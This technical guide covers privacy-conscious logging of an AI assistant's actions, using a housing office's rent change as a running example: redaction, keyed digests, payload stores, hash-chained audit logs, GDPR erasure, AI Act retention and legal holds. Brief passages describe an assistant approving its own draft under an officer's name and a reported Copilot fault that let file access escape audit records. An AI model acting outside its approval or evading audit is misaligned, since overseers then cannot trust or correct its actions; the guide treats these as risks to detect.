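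One study examined 63 research papers and other public documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly included monitoring or traces of the agent's actions, but only 9 clearly included privacy or surveillance concerns. One main coder classified the documents, and no second coder completed a check. A document may also leave out safeguards that a product has. The figures still suggest that developers describe how to record an agent's actions much more often than how to protect the people in those records.

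Full logs also make a security breach worse. An intruder who copied one would get rejected drafts and text that officers had removed, as well as the current notes held in the tenant database.

#### Passwords in the wrong place

Passwords are the clearest example of this problem. Companies normally store a password only as a digest made with a deliberately slow function, so that staff can check a login without being able to read the password. In 2018, Twitter announced that a fault had written passwords to an internal log before this step, leaving readable copies there even though the main database was protected as intended. It found no sign of misuse but advised its more than 300 million users to consider changing their passwords.

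In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million after the company stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. Meta had reported the problem in 2019 and had not made the passwords available to outsiders. The commission found that Meta had failed to protect the passwords properly, to notify it of the breach in time and to document the breach.

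### Redaction

Redaction removes or masks part of a payload before the software logs it. The simplest method works by field. For example, the software keeps `monthly_rent` but replaces `note`, and any field nobody has reviewed, with "[REDACTED]".

Another method, searching the text for patterns, works fairly well for card numbers and for access keys with a standard prefix, but a diagnosis has no standard format. A filter for "cancer" would miss "started chemo last week", and a longer list of medical words would still miss "daughter phoned". A language model could judge the meaning, but it would make mistakes too, and the office would have to give it the note it wanted to protect. Removing the whole value is safer for a free-text field about a person.

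Claude Code can redact a company's settings field by field when it exports them. According to Anthropic, the export keeps true-or-false values, most numbers, and text that can take only a fixed set of values. It replaces other text with "[REDACTED]" and leaves out setting names it doesn't recognise. A rule about reading a particular file becomes `Read([REDACTED])`, so an administrator can see that the rule exists without seeing the file's name. If the office treated payloads this way, a developer who added a "medical circumstances" field to the tenant record would not accidentally add it to the log.

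Redaction often fails because the same text appears in more than one place. When a customer turns on prompt logging, newer versions of Claude Code write the prompt to two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`. Anthropic warns customers who filter out prompts to list both fields in their filters. If tracing is on, Claude Code also copies the prompt into the trace, a separate record of how long each step took. Error messages can also repeat a tool's inputs, and Claude Code logs the full message only if the customer turns on tool details.

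The program that writes the log should therefore redact the text before sending it anywhere. If the monitoring company redacts it instead, that company has already received the diagnosis. An office can test its redaction by putting an invented phrase, such as "purple walrus", in the note of a test tenant's draft and then searching every log, trace and error report for the phrase.

### Why a digest is not anonymous

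With an ordinary digest, a reader can test guesses, and some fields have few enough values to try them all. A rent between 0.00 and 2,000.00 has 200,001 possible values. If the log contains an ordinary digest of the rent alone, this program finds the amount:

```
for i from 0 to 200,000:
    guess = i / 100, written with two decimal places
    if sha256(guess) == logged_digest:
        print guess
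```

A computer that tests a million possible rents per second finds the right one in at most 0.2 seconds. The rent has too few possible values for its digest to hide it, even though SHA-256 works as designed.

A digest of the whole payload is harder to guess, because the reader has to get every value right. If officers chose the reason from a list of 50, a known record and version would leave about 10 million combinations of rent and reason, which the same computer could test in about ten seconds.

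Free text has many more possibilities, but assistants often reuse their phrasing. A colleague who had seen similar notes could fill the gap in "reduced after … diagnosis, daughter phoned" with a thousand illnesses and check each version against the digest. A redacted log makes this easier because it shows the rent, leaving only the note to guess. Adding an ordinary digest of the full payload to a redacted log can therefore undo the redaction.

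This is also why Claude Code's default logs omit the settings digest: according to Anthropic, hashing guesses can recover a short policy.

#### Keys and random values

A keyed digest stops readers without the key from testing guesses. So does adding a new random value to the calculation for each proposal and keeping that value out of the log. If the value has 128 random bits, a computer trying a trillion values per second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all.

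| What the log contains | Can a reader test guesses? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary digest | Yes |
| A digest and the random value used to compute it | Yes, one entry at a time |
| A keyed digest | Only with the key |
| A digest whose random value is stored elsewhere | Only with that value |

A random value stored in the log only stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of digests on every entry. This does little to protect a rent, because the attacker can test all 200,001 amounts for each entry in a fraction of a second.

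A keyed digest protects the rent only if people who can read the log can't obtain the key or get the system to compute digests for them. If the log contains a keyed digest of the rent field alone, another officer, u-311, could draft a rent of 540.00 for a test tenant, look up its digest in the log, and search for other entries with that digest. The office can prevent this by including the proposal identifier in the calculation, so that two proposals with the same rent have different digests.

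Matching digests are sometimes useful. Claude Code logs a stable digest of each plugin's name and source, so a company can count the outside plugins its staff use without recording their names. A tenant's rent and health are more sensitive, and the office has little reason to let people reading the log see which tenants' details match.

A key is easier to manage because one secret covers the whole log, but anyone who steals it can test guesses against every entry. The office must also keep old keys as long as it wants to check old entries. A separate random value for each proposal requires more storage but limits the damage from a leak. It also lets the office prove a single entry to an outsider. For example, the office could give the tenant's lawyer the payload and random value for p-7f3a, which would let the lawyer check the digest but not test guesses about other tenants.

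Neither method makes the log anonymous. The entry still contains record number 4417, which the office can link to a tenant, and the office has the key or random value. The data is therefore still personal data for the office, though it counts as pseudonymised under the GDPR if the office keeps the linking information separate and protected.

### A separate payload store

A payload store keeps the full text available to investigators without showing it to everyone who reads the log. If the server already stores pending proposals in a database, as in the earlier pseudocode, it can move each payload to a store with tighter access after the decision and leave the identifier in the log. The payload contains only the new values, so the server should add the old ones if the record's history doesn't keep them.

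The manager investigating the November complaint could request access to p-7f3a, and the store would record who opened it and why. A security analyst counting approvals would not have access. The server should save the payload to the store before it shows the draft to the officer. That way, a store failure would block a new draft but would not leave an approved change with a pointer to a missing payload.

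OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends storing content externally in production if it is sensitive or there is a lot of it, mainly because external storage allows separate access controls. The April 2026 text does not define a common way to write the pointer to the stored content, so two products may do it differently.

Developers can also misunderstand the settings. OpenTelemetry recommends that the function that uploads content run independently of the switches that control whether content is logged. An office could therefore turn those switches off and still store every prompt, so it has to check both the switches and the upload function to learn what it keeps.

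Claude Code offers a version of this design for complete model requests. According to Anthropic, it can write each request and response to a file and log only the file's location. These files contain the whole conversation so far, including tool results, so they hold far more than one payload. Anthropic advises customers to send the files through a separate log collector. If that collector delivered them to the same monitoring system, with the same permissions, the separation would achieve little.

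Some people need neither the full payload nor the audit entry. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience its own view, with all of them connected to the same action identifier:

| Reader | What the office could show |
|---|---|
| Auditor | The decision, the rule, the digest and the result |
| Manager handling a complaint | The same, plus the payload for that case |
| Developer | The draft and the correction, without the tenant's identity |
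| Tenant | What changed, on whose authority, who is responsible and how to challenge it |

The tenant's view is the one an office is most likely to forget. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and have it reviewed. That document was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

For the rent reduction, metadata with a keyed digest and a pointer is enough to answer all five questions, with the least exposure. If the record's history is reliable, the pointer can refer to version 13 there. The payload store then only needs to hold what the history lacks, mainly rejected drafts, the original versions of edited drafts, and the assistant's stated reason.

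A small office with one system and few log readers could reasonably log full payloads for changes that contain no personal information, such as repair categories. A separate store takes time to build and can fail, and it protects very little if the same two people administer everything.

### Three hard cases

#### An invented diagnosis

Suppose the tenant never had cancer. The assistant confused two conversations or made up the illness, and u-208 rejected the draft. The diagnosis never reached the tenant record, so a full log would contain the only copy of a false statement about a named person's health. Someone searching the log for "cancer" a year later might believe it.

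Developers should still hear about the case, because an invented diagnosis is one of the worst mistakes the assistant could make. The log can record the rejection, the digest and a reason chosen from a short list, such as "incorrect personal information". The draft can be kept in the payload store for a short time, marked as rejected and unverified. If the developers want to keep it as a test case, they should replace the name, record number and any other details that could identify the tenant.

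Without the stored draft, a developer would have the same problem as someone reading Claude Code's default logs, which show that a user rejected a tool call but not which command. A customer can turn on logging of tool details, but the setting covers approved calls as well as rejected ones. Anthropic recommends turning this on only if the monitoring system is approved to hold content as sensitive as the session itself.

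#### A password in the chat

An officer might paste the password for a benefits website into the chat and ask the assistant to look something up. An office that logs prompts would then store the password. If it also logs complete requests to the model, it may store many copies, because each request normally includes the earlier conversation. If the officer pasted the password in the first message and the assistant made 20 requests, the log could contain the password 20 times.

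The office should change the password immediately, before looking for the copies. If it deleted the log entries first, anyone who had already seen the password could still use it. The office can't replace the diagnosis in the same way.

Minimal logging greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the assistant may also put the password in a tool call. When a Claude Code customer turns on tool details, the logs contain the full text of shell commands, however long, and these often include passwords or access keys. The office should not log an ordinary digest of the password either, since people choose passwords that others can guess.

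#### Reviewers' speed and edits

The log for the rent reduction shows that u-208 had the draft on screen for 48 seconds. Across hundreds of drafts, such times could show that officers approve long notes in under a second. Recording them is also a way of monitoring the officers at work.

Claude Code can collect much of this information. With tracing turned on, it measures how long each tool call waits for a permission decision. It also counts accepted and rejected file edits and separates the time a user spends typing and reading from the time the software spends working. These records can include the user's email address. In Cowork, every event includes it, and Anthropic advises customers who are concerned about this to filter it out.

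A manager could easily misuse the figures. An officer who phones the tenant before deciding will look slower and less efficient than one who approves everything. If the office rewarded speed, it would encourage the careless approvals that confirmation is supposed to prevent. A target for rejections would be no better, because staff could meet it by rejecting good drafts. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research that found record-keeping for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and lead staff to resist it.

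Even if the log has no "review time" field, anyone can calculate the review time by subtracting the time of the "shown" entry from the time of the decision. The office needs those times to prove the order of events, so it has to control how people use them. It could report review times only for teams, open an individual's times only when investigating a particular change, and tell staff about both rules in advance. Developers studying the assistant's mistakes need the officers' edits but not the officers' names.

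### What products capture by default

Most of the products below leave out the text of prompts unless somebody turns it on.

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs, and recording the arguments of tool calls is also optional. Anthropic's Claude Code records the length of prompts and responses but not their text. *OpenTelemetry events*, a documentation change for Codex by vishnu-oai, sets prompt logging to "false", so the logs omit the prompt text even after a user turns on log export.

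AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has the opposite default. Once a developer connects it to a monitoring system, it records inputs and outputs unless the developer opts out. If a developer connected a housing assistant built with it to a monitoring system just to measure response times, the assistant could start sending tenants' diagnoses there too.

Microsoft Purview, a compliance and audit product, records each use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, these audit records identify the user, the time and the files Copilot used, but do not contain the text of the prompt or response. Microsoft stores that text separately in the user's mailbox, where authorised staff can search for it. This is close to the design that logs metadata and a pointer.

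| Product | Text captured by default | Information that can still identify people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | None | A conversation identifier, if available |
| Claude Code | None | Email address, if the user signed in with a Claude account |
| Cowork | None | Email address and the names of selected folders |
| Codex | No prompts | Depends on the events exported |
| AI SDK | Inputs and outputs | Anything in the text |
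| Copilot audit records, 2025 | None | User and files |

Metadata can contain personal information, as the folder names in Cowork's events show. If an officer selected a folder labelled with a tenant's name and "medical evidence", every event from that session could include that label.

Settings that turn on text capture can have wider effects than their names suggest. In Claude Code, turning on prompt logging also turns on response logging unless the customer explicitly switches responses off. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, a tool call's arguments have their own optional field but can also appear in the conversation history, so an office that recorded the history and left the arguments field off could still log the rent and the note. NVIDIA warns users of its Guardrails software, which checks a model's inputs and outputs, that captured content includes the full text of prompts and responses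 and may contain personal data.

Who can change these settings also matters. Claude Code ignores content-capture settings in a project's own files, and according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores log-export settings in a project's configuration. If project files could change these settings, someone who controlled a shared project could collect the prompts of everyone who opened it.

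These defaults may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notes that its AI conventions have moved to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the conventions are still under development and that content capture is still optional. An office should repeat the test with the invented phrase after each major update.

#### When a log misses the event

An office that turns off text capture depends on its metadata being complete. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could summarise a file without creating the usual audit record of access if the user asked it not to link to the file in its answer. Microsoft fixed the fault, but a company that had relied on those records could have missed an employee reading confidential files before leaving the company.

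The missing information was the identity of a file, which even a minimal log should contain. The housing office can look for similar gaps by asking its assistant for the same test change directly, as part of a batch, and with an instruction not to mention the record number in its reply. The log should contain a complete set of entries each time.

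## Retention, tampering and deletion

Before the manager opens the log in November, an officer might want to remove their name from an approval, or an administrator might want to hide a fault. The office therefore needs a log that exposes later changes. But the tenant may ask the office to erase the diagnosis, and EU privacy law may require it to comply. If the diagnosis is in the log itself, erasing it looks the same as tampering.

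The office can avoid most of this conflict if it decides, before writing the first entry, what to keep out of the protected log.

### A chain of three entries

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes but doesn't prevent them. A simple way to build one is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. This example uses three of the five entries for the rent reduction, shortened and with invented digests:

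```
ENTRY 1   PROPOSED   p-7f3a, record 4417, version 12
          payload    9c41...e07b
          previous   none
                                  digest of entry 1: a1d0...34bc

ENTRY 2   DECIDED    p-7f3a, approved by u-208
          payload    9c41...e07b
          previous   a1d0...34bc
                                  digest of entry 2: 5b7e...90f2

ENTRY 3   EXECUTED   p-7f3a, saved as version 13
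          previous   5b7e...90f2
                                  digest of entry 3: c392...1d6a
```

The program computes the digest on the right from the whole entry, including the `previous` line, and copies it into the next entry. The digest is not part of the entry it is computed from.

Suppose somebody later changes "u-208" to "u-311" in entry 2. The digest of entry 2 is now e804...7c15, but entry 3 still contains 5b7e...90f2. A short program finds the mismatch:

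```
check(entries, last_digest):
    expected = none
    for each entry, in order:
        if entry.previous != expected:
            report "broken link before this entry"
        expected = sha256(canonical(entry))
    if expected != last_digest:
        report "the end of the log has changed"
```

The program can show that the link between entries 2 and 3 is broken, but not which of the two somebody altered or what it used to contain. Removing entry 2 or swapping two entries would also break a link.

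The last entry needs separate protection because no later entry contains its digest. Somebody could delete entry 3 and leave a shorter chain with no broken links. The program therefore compares the end of the chain with `last_digest`, which must come from outside the log.

In Sharif's format, each session has its own chain, and the first entry has no previous digest. Someone could remove a whole session without breaking any other chain, so an office using the format should also keep a protected list of sessions.

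A chain protects only what the program originally wrote. If the assistant approved its own draft and the log recorded the approval as u-208's decision, the false entry would pass every check.

### Why a checkpoint has to be held elsewhere

An operator who can rewrite the whole log can also repair the chain. After changing the approver in entry 2, the operator replaces the old digest in entry 3 with e804...7c15. This changes entry 3's own digest to 77fc...b208, and the operator continues in the same way to the end of the log, until every link is correct again. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds.

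The rewrite can be detected if the office has given a checkpoint to somebody the operator doesn't control. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest digest, with the time and the number of entries. If the office sent c392...1d6a to its outside auditor on the evening of 12 March, the auditor can check the rewritten log in November and find 77fc...b208 in the same position. To escape detection, the operator would need different entries that produced the same final digest, and nobody knows how to construct them for SHA-256.

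A checkpoint stored in the same database as the entries gives no protection, because the operator can overwrite both. Signing the entries doesn't help if the operator also holds the signing key. A checkpoint reveals tampering only if the auditor compares it with the entries.

The interval between checkpoints determines how long a change can go unnoticed. If the office sends one every midnight, the operator has almost 14 hours to alter the approval that u-208 gave at 10:03. Hourly checkpoints reduce this to an hour at most, and each is only a line of text that contains nothing about the tenant.

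Sharif's format has an optional field for a token from a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs a digest together with the time. An operator who rewrote the March entries in November could obtain new tokens for them, but the authority would date them November. The operator might instead remove the old tokens without replacing them, so the auditor should know how many tokens to expect.

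#### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

A chain is awkward for checking a single entry. Suppose the tenant's lawyer has a trusted checkpoint and wants to confirm that entry 2 is authentic. The lawyer would need every later entry up to the checkpoint, and those entries contain other tenants' record numbers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. For four entries with digests d1 to d4:

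```
left  = sha256(d1 + d2)
right = sha256(d3 + d4)
root  = sha256(left + right)
```

Here "+" means placing one digest after the other. To check entry 2 against the root, the lawyer needs only the entry, d1 and `right`. They compute d2 from the entry, combine it with d1 to get `left`, and combine that with `right` to get the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. For a log with a million entries, the lawyer would need 20 digests, or 640 bytes, and would not see anybody else's entry. The root still has to be stored where the operator can't change it, because an operator can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain.

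A Merkle tree is worth the extra programming if outsiders often check individual entries. A housing office that writes a few hundred entries a day and has one auditor can manage with a hash chain and regular checkpoints.

### Erasing a payload without breaking the chain

If entry 1 contained the tenant's note and the office replaced the note with "[ERASED]", the entry's digest would change and entry 2 would no longer match it. The office would have to leave the chain broken or rewrite it, and a rewritten chain would not match the auditor's checkpoints.

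#### Deleting from a separate store

The full record of the rent reduction avoids the problem because its entries contain only a pointer and a keyed digest. The office can delete `payloads/p-7f3a` without changing any entry, so the chain and the checkpoints still match.

If one key is used for every digest in the log, destroying it would prevent the office from checking the remaining payloads. But as long as the office keeps the key, it can test guesses about the erased note. Using a separate key for each proposal solves this, because the office can delete that key along with the payload.

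The system should then add an entry recording when it erased the payload and on whose authority. Otherwise an auditor who follows the pointer to a missing file can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. The entry should give the number of the tenant's request but not repeat its wording, which may well mention the cancer.

Sometimes the office has to erase the note but keep the rent. With one digest for the whole payload, nobody could check the rent after the note had gone. The office can compute a digest for each field instead:

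```
rent_digest    = keyed digest of the rent, with key A
note_digest    = keyed digest of the note, with key B
payload_digest = sha256(rent_digest + note_digest)
```

The log contains all three. After the office deletes the note and key B, an auditor can still check the rent with key A and confirm that the two field digests together produce the payload digest that u-208 approved.

#### Destroying an encryption key

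The office could also encrypt each payload with a separate key and erase a payload by destroying its key. The encrypted text stays where it is, even inside a chain entry, so no digest changes. This also works for copies that are hard to edit, such as old backups, because they contain only the encrypted text.

Erasing data by destroying its encryption key fails if somebody has copied the key or a backup of it survives. Each payload also needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would erase every tenant's data at once. Encryption that is secure today may not stay secure for as long as the log exists.

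The safest approach for the housing office is to keep encrypted payloads in the separate store, delete them there when it has to, and destroy the keys to make the backups unreadable.

#### Personal data that enters the chain by mistake

An error message might copy the tenant's note into a log entry despite these precautions. Sharif's format provides for a tombstone, a record that replaces the deleted content and preserves the chain. A checking program can't recompute the original digest from a tombstone, so it has to accept the digest already stored in the next entry. Anyone who can create tombstones could therefore use one to remove an embarrassing approval. The office should require a second person to authorise each tombstone.

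The format also has an optional fingerprint, a SHA-256 digest of an action's full content before any redaction. It is meant to prove that the content existed, even after it is erased. Because the digest uses no key, readers could still test guesses about the erased content against it, so an office that wants such a fingerprint should use a keyed digest and destroy the key when it erases the content.

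### What is left after erasure

After the office deletes the payload and its key, the log still shows that u-208 approved a change to the rent and note on record 4417, and that the system saved it as version 13. These details remain personal data about the tenant and the officer.

The digest is a harder case because a digest of personal data can itself be personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, takes this view of keyed digests in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines apply to blockchains, which are hash-chained logs that several participants copy and extend together. Once the organisation has deleted the key, nobody should be able to link the digest to the original, provided that the key never leaked and the algorithm remains secure.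 The EDPB considers digests without a key or random value generally insufficient to keep personal data confidential on a public blockchain.

The EDPB also describes cryptographic commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. With the strongest type, called perfectly hiding, the published value is equally consistent with every possible note. If the office deleted the note and the random value used to create the commitment, even a much faster computer could not recover the text.

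The guidance is less clear on whether to put digests on a blockchain at all. It accepts keyed digests, pointers and commitments where an organisation needs to record something there, but elsewhere advises against recording hashed personal data. It strongly discourages recording plain text. It also does not accept technical impossibility as a reason for failing to delete data from a blockchain, and recommends other tools for organisations that don't need such strong protection against changes.

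Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, although the EDPB suggests the same precautions could be useful there. The housing office is in an easier position than participants in a public blockchain because it can delete its own log. It should still not put checkpoints that contain record numbers on a public blockchain, because a plain digest of the latest entry is enough.

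Erasure limits what the office can prove later:

| Can the office prove... | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| who approved a change to record 4417, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| that nobody has altered the entries since a checkpoint? | Yes | Yes |
| that the saved note matched the approved one? | Yes | No; it has only the logged result of the commit check |
| that the approved note mentioned cancer? | Yes | No |
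| that a copy of the note from another source is authentic? | Yes | No |

The office could go further and make the entry anonymous. It would log random references instead of 4417 and u-208, and keep a separate table linking them to the record and the officer. It would later delete the links and everything else that could reasonably identify the two people. The EDPB observes that an anonymised entry has lost its meaning but still lets people check the integrity of the other entries. The office should therefore wait to anonymise the entry until it no longer needs to know who approved the change.

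Correcting an entry is simpler than erasing it. If the log had the wrong role for u-208, the office could add a later entry with the right one. The EDPB accepts this approach in some cases, although the original mistake stays visible. A correcting entry would not be enough for an invented diagnosis, which the office would have to erase.

### How long to keep the log

#### Privacy law

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the office has to set one for each purpose and be able to justify it. The EDPB rejects the assumption that the lifetime of a blockchain is a suitable retention period.

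A hash chain can grow forever unless developers plan for deletion. One solution is to divide it by month and include the last digest from March in the first entry for April. When the March entries expire, the office deletes them and keeps that digest. It can no longer check anything from March, but the April chain still has a valid starting point.

A tenant can also ask for erasure before the period ends, for instance because the office no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to collect it. The office normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to the extent that it needs the data for one of the purposes in Article 17(3):

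- to comply with EU or national law, or carry out a public task
- to bring or defend legal claims
- to protect freedom of expression and information
- to protect public health
- to archive in the public interest, or for research or statistics, if erasure would seriously harm that work.

These exceptions cover only the data that the purpose requires. A duty to keep accounts may justify storing the rent of 540.00 but not the diagnosis. Keeping the diagnosis could be justified if the tenant threatened to sue over the letter that mentioned the cancer, because the note would then be evidence. The office could keep one restricted copy for the case and still remove the diagnosis from record 4417.

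#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has three articles on logs for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, they divide the work as follows:

| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control |

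Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime, but doesn't require anybody to keep the logs that long. If the supplier hosts some of the logs and the housing office holds others, each must keep its own.

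A six-month retention period would have been too short for the manager's investigation, because a log entry from 12 March could have been deleted by mid-September, two months before the tenant complained. A high-risk system whose errors surface slowly therefore needs a longer period to meet the requirement that retention suit the system's purpose.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, which is still the date in Sharif's draft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of their role in products covered by EU safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the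 high-risk uses.

Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate deadline of 2 August 2030 applies to high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include a municipal housing office.

Most office assistants are not high-risk, probably including one that only fills in what an officer has decided. The three articles set no minimum retention period for them. The office still has to follow the GDPR, its contracts, and any accounting or sector rules. It also has to consider how long a tenant has to bring a claim, which in many countries is several years.

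#### A rule that requires long retention

Banks have much less freedom to delete data. The EDPB notes that EU anti-money-laundering law requires them to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after the customer relationship ends. From 10 July 2027, this requirement will come from a new regulation instead of the existing directive.

The five years start when the customer leaves, so a bank could have to keep a transaction from the first year of a 20-year relationship for almost 25 years. If an assistant drafted the payment, the rule could cover the payee and amount, but it would not automatically cover the assistant's stated reason or a trace of its tool calls. The bank should therefore store the reason and trace separately and delete them sooner.

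### When a court suspends deletion

A legal hold is a duty to keep possible evidence for a court case, even if the organisation would normally delete it. The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how broad a legal hold can be.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs, which the Times and other news organisations wanted as evidence. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion, but the company did not commit to doing so without a court order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

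According to the software developer Simon Willison, the order also covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had kept for 30 days. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (OpenAI, 2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

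The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were. The agreement did not change OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve electronic evidence.

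In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, reported that the organisations accused the company of deleting conversation logs and concealing its ability to search for their content. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was protecting users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

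The requested sanctions could prevent OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million chats as evidence, Moreno (2026) explained in August in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

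A housing office is unlikely to face an order on this scale, but one dispute over a rent reduction could require a hold. Its deletion program should be able to skip selected proposals and still delete the rest. If the office erases payloads by destroying keys, the hold has to cover the keys too, because an encrypted note is useless as evidence without its key. The office should restrict access to the held data, record who ordered the hold and why, and review the hold regularly so that the normal deletion schedule resumes when the case ends. It should also avoid promising tenants that it will always delete data on a fixed date.

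### A sample schedule

The following schedule is an illustration, not legal advice. It assumes that the assistant is not high-risk, that tenants have six years to bring a claim over their rent, and that no legal hold applies.

| Data | Keep for | Reason | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation record | Six years | Show who approved a change if a tenant brings a claim | Delete that month's part of the chain |
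| Rent figures in a saved payload | Six years | Show which amount the officer approved | Delete the figures and their key |
| Note in a saved payload | One year | Investigate complaints | Delete the note and its key |
| Rejected drafts and original versions of edited drafts | 90 days | Find and correct the assistant's mistakes | Delete, or turn into test cases about invented tenants |
| Debugging traces | 14 days | Find software faults | Delete |

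For the rent reduction of 12 March 2026, the office would delete the debugging traces on 26 March and the note in March 2027. The manager investigating in November 2026 could still read the note but not the traces. The office would keep the confirmation record and the rent figures until the end of March 2032, when the newest entry in that month's chain would be six years old.

If the assistant were high-risk, 14 days could be too short a retention period for the traces, because some of them might count as logs that the AI Act requires the office to keep for at least six months. The office would need to identify those entries and store them separately.

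Backups can extend all of these periods. If the office keeps each backup for 35 days, a note deleted after 365 days can survive in a backup until day 400. Destroying the note's key on day 365 would make that copy unreadable if the office had kept the key out of the same backup.
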